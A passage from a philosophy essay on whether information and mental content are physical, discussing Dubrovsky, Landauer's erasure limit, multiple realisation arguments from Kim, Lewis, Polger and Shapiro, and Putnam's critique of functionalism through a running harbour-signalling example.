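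Dubrovsky then distinguishes natural from alien codes. An organism can use a natural code without deciphering it. His examples include one's native language, the nerve impulses from the brain to the muscles of the hand, and a friend's smile, which people understand without analysing the movements of the face. An alien code is useless to the organism until something converts it into a natural one. Since information always has a carrier, nobody can extract it in a bare form, and deciphering only replaces one code with another.

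The brain activity X is a natural code in that it gives me the image directly, but an alien code in that I know nothing about where X is in my brain or how it works. Dubrovsky explains this ignorance by evolution. Because the same information can have different carriers, an animal that needs to know about a predator gains nothing from perceiving the neurons that carry the information. Neuroscientists want to understand those neurons, so they have to work backwards from a known content, such as what a person reports seeing, to the unknown code. Dubrovsky expects this to be harder than reading the content of a known code, because several codes might carry the same content.

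This explanation weakens one of his starting points, that experiences are not physical because they have no mass or location. If evolution has left us unaware of the carriers of our experiences, an experience would seem on introspection to have no mass or location even if it were a brain process.

He also claims that information has its own kind of causation. He argues that when a teacher tells a student to come closer and the student does, the content of the words determines the result, because other words, or physically very different signals, could have had exactly the same effect. Similarly, the wish for light leads someone to press a desk lamp's button by starting a series of code conversions in the brain. Dubrovsky (2025), in *On the Concepts of Mental Causation and Informational Causation*, contrasts this with physical causation, in which the physical properties of the cause alone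 fix the effect. In informational causation, the effect also depends on an established code.

The size of this contrast depends on what counts as part of the cause. The sound of the teacher's voice does not by itself explain why the student walks over, since someone who didn't know the language would stay put. But on Dubrovsky's own first assumption, the student's knowledge of the language has a physical carrier in the student's brain. If the cause includes both the sound and the brain, Dubrovsky has given no reason to think that physical causes fail to explain this movement on this occasion. A purely physical account would leave out what this occasion shares with others on which the teacher beckons or writes a note. Fodor made the same point about laws in economics, and it is compatible with every step being physical. Dubrovsky accepts this when he writes that informational causation does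 not contradict physical causation, and that when one thought turns into another, one carrier turns into another.

### Whether one experience has one code

According to Dubrovsky, A and X stand in "mutual single-valued correspondence", meaning that each A has exactly one X and each X has exactly one A. But his second assumption is that the same information can have many carriers. Without some restriction, these two claims contradict each other.

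The contradiction disappears if the correspondence holds only within a particular system and only while its code lasts. In Morse code, for example, the standard table gives each letter one signal, but a different table could have given it another. Dubrovsky probably means something similar, because he says that a code dependence may last for a single action, a lifetime or the whole history of a species.

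But his claim means very different things depending on the period. For a single occasion, it means only that one person's experience has one carrier at the time, which any token physicalist would also say. For a whole species, it means that everyone who has a certain experience shares a neural code for it, which is close to what identity theorists need if they restrict their theory to human beings. Dubrovsky seems to expect at least some such sharing. He writes that the carriers of a given experience have "essentially general characteristics", and he proposes looking for them with very simple experiences, such as glimpsing a white square on a black background in a dark room. Researchers would establish what stays constant in both the experience and the brain activity, first across one person's trials and then across different people.

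Dubrovsky also infers from the correspondence that a description of A's structure and dynamics can serve as a first model of X, but this does not follow. The Morse table pairs *a* with dot-dash, yet nobody could work out the signal from the letter's shape. The timing of an experience may be a guide to the timing of its carrier, since he takes the two to be simultaneous. Its other features would be a guide only if the code preserved structure, as a map preserves the relative positions of towns. Perhaps brain codes do so, but a code that arose by historical accident need not.

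Dubrovsky reports that his critic A. A. Zhudina considers his theory an identity theory, or close to one, because it never allows a mental state without a brain process. He answers that he has never believed in mental states without brain processes, and that functionalists, Thomas Nagel and John Searle have also argued against the identity theory. His logic is sound, because one thing can depend on another without being identical to it. *Hamlet* cannot exist on stage without performances, but it is not identical with any of them. It is less clear how far he disagrees with physicalists in general. He calls his solution strictly materialist and complains that analytic philosophers treat "physical" and "material" as the same. He denies that experiences have the properties physicists measure, but he does not place them outside nature.

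### Landauer and the cost of erasing a bit

Dubrovsky's first assumption is also Landauer's main reason for saying that information *is* physical. Landauer held that information is inevitably tied to a physical representation, such as a mark on paper, a hole in a punched card or an electric charge. He concluded that the laws of physics and the parts available in the universe limit what anyone can do with it.

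In 1961 Landauer identified one such limit. Erasing a bit means putting a system that could be in either of two states into one fixed state, whichever it was in before. Landauer argued that this must release heat of at least

Q = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. A box that contains a single atom shows where the formula comes from. The atom is in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. To erase the bit without checking where the atom is, someone removes the partition, so that the atom can move through the whole box, and then slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the atom is confined to the left half. A one-atom gas of volume V has pressure kT/V, so halving its volume at constant temperature takes work of kT ln 2, and this energy leaves the box as heat. At 300 K, which is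 about 27 °C,

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At this minimum rate, one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Wiping the lookout's 7-bit report from its switches would release at least 2.0 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. According to *The physics of forgetting*, the limit is the same for every way of encoding and erasing the information.

*Information Is Not Physical* (2026) accepts the limit and reports that the heat measured in experiments approaches kT ln 2 when erasure is slow enough. Others question the limit's foundations. *Disentangling Brillouin's negentropy law of information and Landauer's law on data erasure* (Lairez, 2025) contrasts Landauer's law with an earlier one by Léon Brillouin that also links information with energy. Lairez considers Brillouin's law very robust because it rests on established thermodynamics and Shannon's mathematics, whereas Landauer's rests on the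 simple idea that information needs a material embodiment. The philosopher John D. Norton goes further and argues that ideas about information and computing add nothing to the analysis of heat.

Even if the limit is correct, it doesn't show that content is physical. *Information Is Not Physical* points out that the limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which reduces two possibilities to one, and not for keeping the bit in memory. Landauer would not have denied this, since his *Information is Physical* opens with the statement that computers have no unavoidable energy consumption per step. The minimum energy also depends on the number of possibilities and not on what they mean, so it would be the same for erasing the report about the knight on the chessboard as for erasing the one about the ship. Landauer's limit therefore applies to the physical record and to Shannon's quantity,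 but it doesn't explain what makes the record a report about a Greek ship.

### Why information can change medium

The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto gave a different reply in *Constructor Theory of Information* (2015). They ask what the laws of physics must be like for a report to pass from flags to ink. Wayfarer takes it for granted that this can happen and asks what it shows about the report.

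They state physical laws in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. On their account, a system can carry information if it has two or more states that can be changed into one another in every combination, and if whichever state it is in can be copied to a second system without changing the first. An on-off switch qualifies because someone can flip it or set another switch to match it, but a switch that has rusted solid does not, because it could not have been in any other state. Whether something carries information therefore depends partly on what could have happened to it, not just on its actual state.

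Deutsch and Marletto then propose a law of nature, the interoperability principle, which implies that information in any such medium can be copied to any other with enough capacity. Logic alone does not guarantee this, since one can imagine a world in which coloured cloth affects only other cloth and ink affects only ink. Even in the actual world, quantum theory rules out a device that could copy every possible state of a particle.

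If they are right, the harbour example depends on physics, and the fact that a report can easily change medium is poor evidence that it lies outside the physical world. They compare information to energy, whose laws hold whatever kind of system has it, rather than treating it as an ordinary physical quantity. But like Shannon, they leave meaning out. Their theory explains how a pattern of on and off can get from flags to a log-book, whether or not the pattern means anything.

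### Timpson on the word "information"

Christopher Timpson, a philosopher of physics, agrees with Wayfarer that information is not physical, but doesn't find this puzzling. As Lombardi, Fortin and López explain in *Deflating the deflationary view of information*, Timpson holds that "information" is an abstract noun, like "truth", and doesn't name a thing or a substance. The particular sequence of symbols a source produces is a token, and the aim of communication is to produce another token of the same type somewhere else. The sender transmits the type, which is abstract and has no location. Timpson therefore warns against thinking that transmitting information is like transporting butter or piping water.

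Timpson applied this to quantum teleportation, in which physicists recreate the state of one particle in another, distant one. They have to send only two ordinary bits, although specifying the state could take an unlimited amount of information. Some physicists looked for a hidden route for the rest, and one proposal was that it travels backwards in time. Timpson answers that once someone has described the physical processes, there is no further question about how the information got there. Likewise, a full account of the flags, the telescope, the Morse key and the pen in the harbour example leaves no further question about how the content travelled.

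Lombardi and colleagues raise two objections, the first of which is about types. In Shannon's theory, the receiver only has to be able to tell which message the sender selected, and the signals at the two ends may be completely different. The source could be a die and the destination a panel of lights. It is hard to see how a face of the die and a light could be tokens of one type, unless any two things can be, in which case the distinction between type and token is useless. The flags and the log entry raise the same difficulty. The type that would cover both, "report that a Greek ship is arriving", is defined by content, so it can't be used to explain what content is.

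They also object to drawing conclusions about the world from grammar, because in their view physics determines what is physical. Position and electric charge are abstract too, and it makes no sense to ask where position is located, but both are physical. What physicists accept as physical can also change. They once thought of every wave as a change in some material medium, and later came to accept fields that need no medium. Energy was at first little more than a way to calculate how much work a system could do, and it is now fundamental to every branch of physics. Lombardi and colleagues think that information may be undergoing a similar change, though they allow that the word has several legitimate interpretations, some of which are not physical.

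This is a good reply to Timpson's argument from grammar, but it doesn't help show that *content* is physical, because Lombardi and colleagues are discussing Shannon's quantity. If the test is playing a role in physics, the content that a Greek ship is arriving this afternoon fails it, because no physical law mentions Greek ships.

### From "no one carrier" to "not physical"

If Fodor is right, money fails that test as well. So "physical" may have a narrow sense, covering only what physicists have laws about, or a broad one, covering anything that consists entirely in how physical things are arranged and what they do. Content is not physical in the narrow sense, but neither are money, traffic jams or parliaments. The variety of content's carriers isn't enough to show that it is not physical in the broad sense.

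Many familiar things have equally varied carriers. A melody can be in the air, in the groove of a record or on a printed page. The letter *A* can be made of ink, stone or neon tubing. A chess position can be set up with wooden pieces or with helicopters on rooftops. None of these is identical with any one of its carriers, but few people would conclude that chess is non-physical.

Popper would have accepted that conclusion, or one very like it, because he placed symphonies in World 3. Persuading someone who agrees with him takes a different example, such as mass. A block of lead and a sack of feathers can each have a mass of one kilogram while having little else in common, so having that mass is not the same as being made of lead or of feathers. By the reasoning used for content, having that mass should then be non-physical, yet mass is clearly a physical property. An opponent could accept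 even this, on the ground that all properties are abstract. But thoughts would then be non-physical only in the sense that having a mass of one kilogram is, which is a weaker claim than any dualist wants to make.

One can also deny that shared properties exist apart from the things that have them. In the discussion under Wayfarer's post, Andrew M recommended Aristotle's view over Plato's. Plato held that physical things are representations of forms that exist independently of them, while Aristotle held that the form is in the things themselves, so that roundness is in round coins and wheels. If content is like this, it is in the flags and the log entry, and it would cease to exist if all its carriers were destroyed.

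### Propositions and mental states

The anti-physicalist may still be right about abstract objects. Perhaps infinitely many numbers exist without anyone counting them, and a theory has consequences that nobody has drawn. Propositions may also exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, and stand in relations that seem unlike any physical relation. For example, "the ship is Greek" follows from "the ship is a three-masted Greek ship", and would do so even if nobody had ever built such a ship. The harbour example does not prove any of this, but the replies from physics do not refute it.

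Even if all of this is true, it tells us little about minds, because a proposition is not a mental state. The harbourmaster's belief that the ship arrives this afternoon begins when he reads the log, makes him clear a berth, and ends if he hears that the ship has sunk. The proposition doesn't begin at any time or make him do anything. If the lookout believes it too, there are two beliefs but only one proposition. Popper insists on this distinction, saying that calling a belief unshakeable describes someone's state of mind, whereas calling it true also describes its content. He also thinks brain processes are probably closely connected with thought processes, so the relation between World 1 and World 2 remains a separate question, whatever World 3 contains.

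A physicalist can therefore accept that abstract propositions exist and still hold that believing is something brains do. Weight is a rough parallel. Saying that a parcel weighs five kilograms relates it to the number 5, which is not a physical object, but the parcel's weight is still physical. In the same way, saying that the harbourmaster believes the ship is arriving relates him to a proposition, and what relates him to it may be the state of his brain, perhaps together with his past dealings with ships and log-books. The parallel is incomplete, because we know what makes 5 the right number for the parcel, while a physicalist still has to explain what about the harbourmaster makes this the proposition he believes, rather than one about a knight on a chessboard.

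## The identity theorists' reply that the carriers may be alike in kind

If believing is something brains do, it is easy to explain how the harbourmaster's belief makes him clear a berth. His arm moves because of events in his nerves and brain, and his belief is one of those events. Gozzano and Hill set out the same argument about pain. Physical events seem always to have physical causes, so when someone cringes, some brain state, B, causes the cringe. If pain is B, then "pain causes cringing" and "B causes cringing" state the same fact. If pain is something else, it only duplicates what B already does, and it is hard to see how it could make any difference.

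A token physicalist can say this about each particular cringe. Type identity theorists also want to explain why pain in general makes people cringe, and they do so by saying that pain in general is B. This works only if pain is a single kind of brain state, so they have to show that the variety of brains is less of a problem than Putnam and Fodor thought.

### Sorting minds and brains equally finely

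No two glasses of water have their molecules in the same arrangement. Someone who classified the molecules by exact arrangement, but the liquid simply as water, would find an enormous number of physical kinds for one kind of liquid. This happens because the molecules are classified much more finely than the liquid, so nobody would conclude from it that water isn't H₂O.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that the case for multiple realisation rests on the same mistake. They discuss hunger, which Putnam thought people and octopuses might share. They do share it if hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food. But people and octopuses look for different foods in different ways, and anyone who takes this into account will say that their mental states differ too. The usual argument ignores such differences between minds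 while treating differences between brains as decisive. In a later version of the paper, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) call this a methodological error. They expect the following pattern:

| | Brain states sorted coarsely | Brain states sorted finely |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental states sorted coarsely** | one to one | one mental kind, many brain kinds |
| **Mental states sorted finely** | many mental kinds, one brain kind | one to one |

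They add that neuroscientists sort brains coarsely. At the start of the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by cell type and layer thickness. He also compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers still study vision in macaques because they expect much of what they find to hold for people. Bechtel and Mundale call the philosopher's notion of a "brain state" something of a fiction, since neuroscientists usually talk about activity in a part of the brain instead.

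This diagnosis explains well why the octopus example persuades people so quickly, but it is less clear that it shows that minds and brains match one to one. "Coarse" and "fine" compare two ways of sorting the same things, and there is no common scale on which a classification of beliefs is exactly as fine as a classification of brain activity. If we may keep adjusting both classifications until they match, they will always match, and the match won't be evidence for anything. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *What is "the grain problem"?* complained that Bechtel and Mundale seem to want the argument to guarantee a unique realisation for every psychological property. Their best answer is that the purpose of a comparison should determine how finely it sorts things. Someone who wants to predict the effects of brain damage, for instance, has a reason to count some differences and ignore others.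 But it is then an open question whether the match will be one to one.

In the harbour example, the clerk's note and the Morse transmission contain the same letters in the same order, so their contents agree however finely one sorts them. Yet one carrier is ink and the other is a series of signals. They belong to one kind only if a sequence of letters counts as a kind of carrier, which depends on what one sorts by rather than how finely one sorts.

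The reply also risks circularity. Bechtel and Mundale stress that neuroscientists use psychological functions to draw the boundaries between brain areas. If two areas have the same name partly because both serve vision, the shared name is weak evidence that vision has a single physical basis. Neuroscientists also use cell types and connections, which provide more independent evidence.

Another objection, from Sungsu Kim's *Testing Multiple Realizability* (2002), is that Bechtel and Mundale rely on the wrong sort of evidence, because the brain structures they compare are homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor. The relevant evidence would come from similar traits that evolved separately. Monkeys and people would have similar visual areas even if a very different arrangement could do the same job, since both inherited theirs. This objection is serious for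 a theory about every creature that can see or feel hunger, but it matters much less for a theory only about human beings, since the lookout and the harbourmaster are both human and their brains have the same ancestry.

### One identity for each kind of creature

Some identity theorists limit their claims in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 by comparing pain to the winning number in a lottery. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 seem inconsistent until one adds that there is one winning number per week, and that 03 won this week and 61 last week. Similarly, pain can be one physical state in people and another in molluscs, as long as it is only one state in each type of creature.

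The comparison works because Lewis thought that "pain" resembles "the winning number" in meaning. Both pick something out by description. Gozzano and Hill summarise the argument:

1. Pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, roughly the one in the functionalists' definition.
2. Brain state B plays that role.
3. So pain is brain state B.

The first premise comes from the meaning of the word "pain", and the second from research. A functionalist could accept almost all of this. But functionalists take pain to be the state of having some state that plays the role, while Lewis took it to be the state that plays it. On his view, if another state plays the role in octopuses, then pain in octopuses is that other state.

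Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gives such local identities a general form. Where Fodor's opponents needed a bridge law that held for every creature, M ↔ P, Kim needs only

S → (M ↔ P),

which means that anything with physical structure S is in mental state M exactly when it is in physical state P. There is one such law for people, another for reptiles and perhaps another for Martians. Kim thinks that most scientific reductions are local. Temperature is a common example. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the account for a solid is slightly different, and even a vacuum can have a temperature although it has no molecules. Physicists still regard their explanation of temperature as a success.

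Ned Block objects that this avoids the main question, which is what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains. Kim answers that they share a causal role. This is also the functionalist's answer, but Kim says that local identity theorists are just as entitled to it. That seems right, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to defend the equivalence thesis. Suppose that a Martian pilot reads the log-book and comes to believe that the ship arrives this afternoon. On the local theory, the pilot's belief is one kind of physical state and the harbourmaster's is another, and they are the same belief because they share a causal role. Each belief is still a physical state, but what the two have in common is not a kind of brain state.

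Functionalists also object that local identities would prevent psychologists from stating laws that hold across species. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elliott Sober's reply that scientists do not always look for the broadest generalisation, and that a deeper explanation of fewer cases may be worth more.

It is harder to say how local the identities have to be. Kim concedes that even one species may be too broad, since brains differ from person to person and change with age and injury. But he points out that neuroscientists look for findings that hold for most normal members of a species, and that their work would make little sense if people differed enormously. He adds that even if they did, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain. This is true, but Ronald Endicott observes that if the types become narrow enough, the theory no longer identifies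 types. A law that covers only the harbourmaster's brain this afternoon amounts to little more than the claim that this belief is this brain event, which token physicalists already accept.

### Disjunctive kinds and Kim's dilemma

An identity theorist who wants one identity for all creatures can combine the local identities into a disjunction. Let N₁ be the state that plays the role of pain in people, N₂ the one in reptiles and N₃ the one in Martians. Pain is then the state of being in N₁ or N₂ or N₃. Putnam dismissed such a disjunction as ad hoc, and Fodor argued that it could not be a kind, because it has no place in a law. Kim agrees with Fodor about the disjunction, but argues that this is as much a problem for functionalists as for identity theorists.

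Kim's example is jade. People once took jade for a single mineral, but it is really two, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. "All jade is green" looks like a law, and millions of green samples might seem to confirm it. But suppose someone checks the records and finds that every one of those samples was jadeite. They would then be no evidence about nephrite, and so the general statement would not be well confirmed after all. If it were, anyone could confirm claims about things they had never examined:

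1. Many samples of F confirm that all Fs are G.
2. Each of those samples is also an instance of "everything that is F or H is G".
3. That statement implies that all Hs are G.
4. So the samples of F confirm that all Hs are G, although nobody has looked at a single H.

Describing a kind with an "or" does not always cause this trouble. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet green emeralds from Africa are good evidence that other emeralds are green, because emeralds are alike in the relevant way wherever they come from. Kim denies that jade is a scientific kind because jadeite and nephrite are not alike in this way.

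Kim argues that pain is in the same position as jade. Functionalists say that being in pain is having some property that plays a certain role. If N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the only properties that play it, then being in pain is having one of those three, which is the disjunction that Fodor refused to count as a kind. If the three properties share enough causal powers to support laws, they are similar enough for an identity theorist to treat them as one physical kind. If they don't, there are no laws about pain in general, and psychology splits into separate sciences of humans, reptiles and Martians. For example, if sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, that is because of how human brains work, so it gives us little reason to expect the same of Martians.

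Functionalists can reply, as Block and several others have, that the three states must have *something* causal in common, or they wouldn't all play the role. In the harbour example, "Reports of a Greek ship fade in sunlight" may be true of flags and ink but makes no sense for sound, so we can't learn anything about the Morse from evidence about the flags. But if "Reports of a Greek ship lead the harbourmaster to clear a berth" has held for reports in ink and in Morse, it will probably hold for a report by telephone. A mixed collection can therefore support some generalisations and not others. The one about the berth holds because people choose carriers that will have this effect. In brains, evolution or learning would have to select states for their effects. It isn't clear how far the similarity between those states would extend beyond the effects that functionalists use to define them, and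 Kim's anxiety example is about an effect outside the definition.

Fodor also argued from scientific method. Since the list of possible realisers has no definite end, a law about "pain" is stronger than a law about the items listed so far, and scientists prefer the stronger claim as long as the evidence allows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is a reason to avoid disjunctions, not a proof that disjunctive kinds don't exist. Some disjunctions also look harmless. For example, everything coloured is red, blue, yellow or some other colour, and being coloured seems to be a perfectly good property.

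Kim leaves two options open. One is to identify pain with the disjunction of its physical realisers. This saves the equivalence thesis but makes it uninformative, because one could write such a list for anything that has physical realisers. The other is to say that we have a single *concept* of pain, as we do of jade, but that no single property corresponds to it. This gives up the thesis for pain in general but keeps it for human pain.

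### When a difference is enough

All these replies depend on when two realisers differ enough to count as different. In *On Multiple Realization*, a 2017 article for the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro say that, as far as they know, nobody had set out conditions for this before they did. On their account, As and Bs are multiple realisers of a kind if:

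1. One system of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another system puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second system to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The difference between them in the second system is distinct from the variation that is normal within the kind in the first.

Digital and analogue watches meet the conditions. Both are watches, but a jeweller who repairs them will treat them as different kinds of thing. The jeweller tells them apart by their mechanisms, which are also what make each of them keep time, so the third condition holds. They also differ more than one expects watches of the same sort to differ. Two analogue watches fail if the only difference is that one has a slightly longer minute hand, because watches of the same sort often differ in such ways. A watch and an hourglass also fail,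 because although both measure time, an hourglass is too unlike a watch to be of the same kind.

The third condition matters most. Shapiro makes a similar point with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal does not make them different realisations of a corkscrew.

In the harbour, the flags and the Morse pass the test. The clerks group them together as reports of the same ship, while a signalling engineer would put them in different kinds, because one consists of coloured patterns and the other of long and short signals. Given the code books, those patterns and signals also make each of them a report of a Greek ship. And the flags differ from the Morse much more than a new flag differs from a faded one. The handwritten note and the Morse pass too, since the clerk recognises a letter by its shape in the note and by its timing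 in the Morse. Two log entries in different handwriting fail, like the watches with different minute hands. Morse from a lamp and Morse from a steam-horn are closer to the corkscrews. One is light and the other sound, but timing identifies the letters in both, so an identity theorist could reasonably say that they carry the report in the same way.

In the test for two brains, the lookout and the harbourmaster both believe that the ship arrives this afternoon. Psychologists must have grounds for treating this as one kind of state, beyond the fact that both men would say yes if asked. Neuroscientists, using the classification they use for other purposes, must put the underlying activity in different kinds, and a difference in which cells are active is not enough. The difference must also lie in what makes the activity that belief, such as how it stores the information or leads to action, rather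 than in something like the blood supply. Finally, it must be more than the neural side of an ordinary psychological difference. If the lookout remembers the sight of the masts and the harbourmaster remembers a line of handwriting, some of the difference between their brains will be due to those memories. Researchers would have to examine the belief as closely as the brain to separate the effects of such memories from a difference in how the two brains carry the belief.

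Applying the conditions still takes judgement, since someone has to choose the two classifications and decide which differences are normal. Polger and Shapiro admit that this is not easy to make precise, but their main point doesn't require precision. They hold that anyone who uses multiple realisation to reject the identity theory owes some account of sameness and difference. They argue that the cases philosophers cite, including the brain's ability to reorganise after injury, often fall well short of the conditions. They conclude that some psychological kinds are neural kinds and that others may have several realisers. Polger (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, gives memory as a probable example of a kind with several realisers, since people remember using the hippocampus and bees using the mushroom bodies, which are very different structures.

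### Why multiple realisation seems obvious

The philosopher Carrie Figdor remarks that people still argue for multiple realisation in existing creatures mainly by intuition and analogy, as many critics have pointed out. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) suggest the analogy behind this is the one Pinker also drew, between thinking and running a program. They think the argument from computers to minds proves less than it seems to.

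The argument works only if thinking *is* computing. It isn't enough for thinking to resemble computing or to have a useful computer model. We can describe digestion as a function that takes in undigested food and outputs digested food, but this is a poor reason to call the stomach a computer.

Polger and Shapiro argue that even if thinking is computing, it needn't have many realisers, because computation is "abstract" in two senses that are easy to confuse, and neither implies many realisers. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, is abstract in the first sense. It has unlimited memory, which no physical thing has, so no physical thing is identical with a Turing machine. That would be true even if all physical computers were built alike. In the second sense, a description is abstract when it leaves out detail, which doesn't give the thing described any more realisers. Water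 described as the stuff that fills the oceans is still H₂O. Brains are physical systems, so only the second sense applies to them, and a physical system that computes may need very particular materials to do so.

They make the same criticism of Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who defines computation by its medium independence. In some passages he explains medium independence as a special case of multiple realisability, which makes the argument from one to the other circular. In others he says that a computation responds only to certain differences within the things it processes, not to their other physical properties. But many physical processes are like that, including some that nobody calls computations. A ball, for example, rolls down a slope in the same way whether it is red or blue.

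Functionalists can still point to particular machines, such as the relay and water parity checkers, which appear to meet all four conditions. The two machines do the same job, an electrician and a plumber would put them in different kinds, and they differ in the parts that do the checking. Polger and Shapiro can accept this, because they claim only that physical computing systems do not *always* have multiple realisers. They reject the step from "thinking is computing" to "thinking has many realisers" when it is taken without examining what this particular computing requires.

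Polger and Shapiro also question Fodor's use of Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives good money out of circulation. They point out that the law depends on a physical difference between coins. When some coins have lost metal through wear or clipping, people spend those and save the heavier ones. This makes it an odd example of a law to which physical differences are irrelevant. Fodor could answer that the law holds for both gold and silver, and Polger and Shapiro agree that it applies to various currencies, but it doesn't follow that any material would do. They add that people can use almost anything as money only because people can use almost anything as a conventional symbol.

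Flags, Morse and ink can all carry the harbour report, so it is a case of one kind with several realisers, and identity theorists can accept this. But they carry the report because people agreed on codes, and people could have agreed to use lanterns or coloured smoke instead. Nobody agreed on which neural activity would go with the harbourmaster's belief. The harbour example therefore shows that multiple realisation is possible in general, but only evidence about brains can show whether beliefs are multiply realised.

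## Putnam's later case against functionalism from beliefs held in different languages

If researchers did find several kinds of neural carrier for one belief, functionalists would say that the carriers share a role. In 1967 Putnam took this role to be a place in something like a program, but by 1988 he had changed his mind. In *Representation and Reality* he extended his old argument against the identity theory to his own theory, arguing that the same mental state can occur in systems with different programs, just as it can in systems made of different materials.

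One of Putnam's examples is a Thai speaker who believes that a *meew* is on the mat and an English speaker who believes that a cat is. *Meew* is Thai for "cat", so the two seem to believe the same thing. But Putnam supposes that a typical Thai villager has seen only the cats that English speakers call Siamese. The villager pictures a slender, pale animal with a dark face and recognises cats by those features, while the English speaker may picture a tabby. The two speakers go through different steps from seeing an animal to believing something about it, and they then draw some different conclusions.

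This is a problem for functionalism as Putnam once imagined it. On that view, believing that there is milk in the shop means having a certain formula of an inner language in a "belief register", and wanting milk means having another in a "desire register". A program works on both formulas and sends the person shopping. To share the belief, the Thai and English speakers would need the same formula, or formulas that their programs treat alike. Putnam came to think that they need neither, because the same belief can occur in different programs as well as in different materials. He still held that people, robots and silicon creatures could share beliefs, but he no longer thought that they would do so by sharing a program.

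The argument runs as follows.

1. People do not hold or test beliefs one at a time, so what a belief leads someone to expect or do depends on the person's other beliefs.
2. Two people can therefore share a belief although their computational states differ, even in the part that concerns that belief.
3. Nothing settles whether they share it except the practice of interpreting people well, which is largely a matter of deciding which differences to ignore.
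4. There might still be some relation, definable in terms of programs and physics, that unites the states of everyone who shares the belief.
5. But to find it, someone would have to survey every way in which any possible creature could think, and no possible creature could do that.

### Beliefs that come in networks

The first step is a form of holism, which Putnam takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. On this view, a belief has no fixed set of consequences of its own. If you hear that a thief came in through a window with muddy ground below it, you expect footprints in the mud. If you then hear that the thief was on stilts, you expect small holes instead, although you still believe that the thief came in through the window. Similarly, two ancient Egyptians might both believe that a cat is on the mat, but if only one of them thinks that cats are divine, only that one will hesitate to push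 it off.

One might hope that a definition picks out the part of a word's role that has to stay the same. Putnam's counterexample is momentum, which physicists once defined as mass times velocity. They also held that colliding bodies keep the same total momentum. Einstein showed that in special relativity these cannot both be right, and that the quantity that stays the same is

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

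where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds this hardly differs from mv, but at six-tenths of the speed of light it is 25 per cent larger. Physicists gave up the definition and kept the conservation law, and they said that they had learned something about momentum, not that they had begun to talk about something else.

Interpreters routinely treat two people's words as having the same meaning even when their beliefs differ. Someone who reads "plant" in a letter written two hundred years ago takes it to mean plant, although the writer knew nothing of photosynthesis. Philosophers call this charity, because it lets many of the writer's beliefs come out true. But charity can go too far. The metallurgist Cyril Stanley Smith once joked to Putnam that phlogiston, the substance chemists used to think escaped from burning things, really exists, and that those chemists had been talking about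 valence electrons but had got some of the properties wrong. Nobody accepts this, yet no rule explains why charity is reasonable for plants and excessive for phlogiston. Putnam thinks that deciding such cases can take all the intelligence we have.

The same variety exists in how people learn from experience. In one family of rules, due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, someone who has met *n* cats, *s* of which scratched, gives the next cat a probability of scratching of

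(s + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where λ measures caution. After ten cats that all scratched, a thinker with λ = 2 puts the probability at 11/12, or about 0.92. A thinker with λ = 100 puts it at 60/110, or about 0.55. Putnam suggests that a species whose members are very hard to injure could afford the second kind of caution. Both thinkers can wonder whether the next cat will scratch, but their programs treat the question differently, and nothing inside either program marks it as the same question.

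### The relation that would unite all believers

A functionalist can give up the idea that speakers of different languages share one state and look instead for an equivalence between their states. States of different machines can correspond, as the four-state counter and the parity checker showed, and perhaps the Thai speaker's state and the English speaker's state correspond in some more complicated way. Putnam had taken this idea seriously, and he gives a good argument for it. Good interpreters can tell that *meew* means cat. If interpreters are themselves machines of the kind functionalists describe, then a machine can tell this, so there must be a relation for it to compute.

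Putnam objects that this relation would have to work for every possible believer. An interpreter cannot find out what physicists mean by "spin" without learning some quantum mechanics. To compare it with a term used by physicists on another planet, the interpreter would have to learn their theory as well. A relation that held for all believers would therefore need to cover every theory that any creature might devise, including theories from societies more sophisticated than ours. It might also need facts about the whole universe, since these may affect whether a term in someone's cosmology refers to anything.

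An endless list of situations, each paired with the state that counts as the belief in that situation, would be no substitute for a general rule. Like the disjunctions Fodor rejected, a list that follows no rule has no place in a law, and Putnam adds that it explains nothing. He allows that a theory of interpretation might exist for one language in one fixed setting. Kim made a similar concession in response to Putnam's octopus example when he limited identities to one kind of creature. But a functionalist who accepts the limit to one language and setting gives up the advantage functionalism was meant to have over the identity theory.

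Putnam supports his objection with an analogy from logic. Suppose that a formal system S captures every proof that a human mathematician could accept, and that mathematicians can see that S is sound, meaning that its axioms are true and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. They can then prove that S is consistent, because a sound system never yields "1 = 0". By hypothesis S captures this proof too, so S proves its own consistency. But Kurt Gödel showed that a system of this strength can do so only if it is inconsistent. So if any system captures all our proofs, we can't see that it is sound. Putnam thinks that our capacity to interpret one another likewise goes beyond any account of it that we could write down and recognise as correct. He denies that any program could define what a correct translation is, but not that programs can translate.

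In *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* (2003), Jeff Buechner argues that there are severe problems with Putnam's use of Gödel, his argument that there can be no local computational reductions, and the theorem in the appendix to Putnam's book that everything has every functional organisation.

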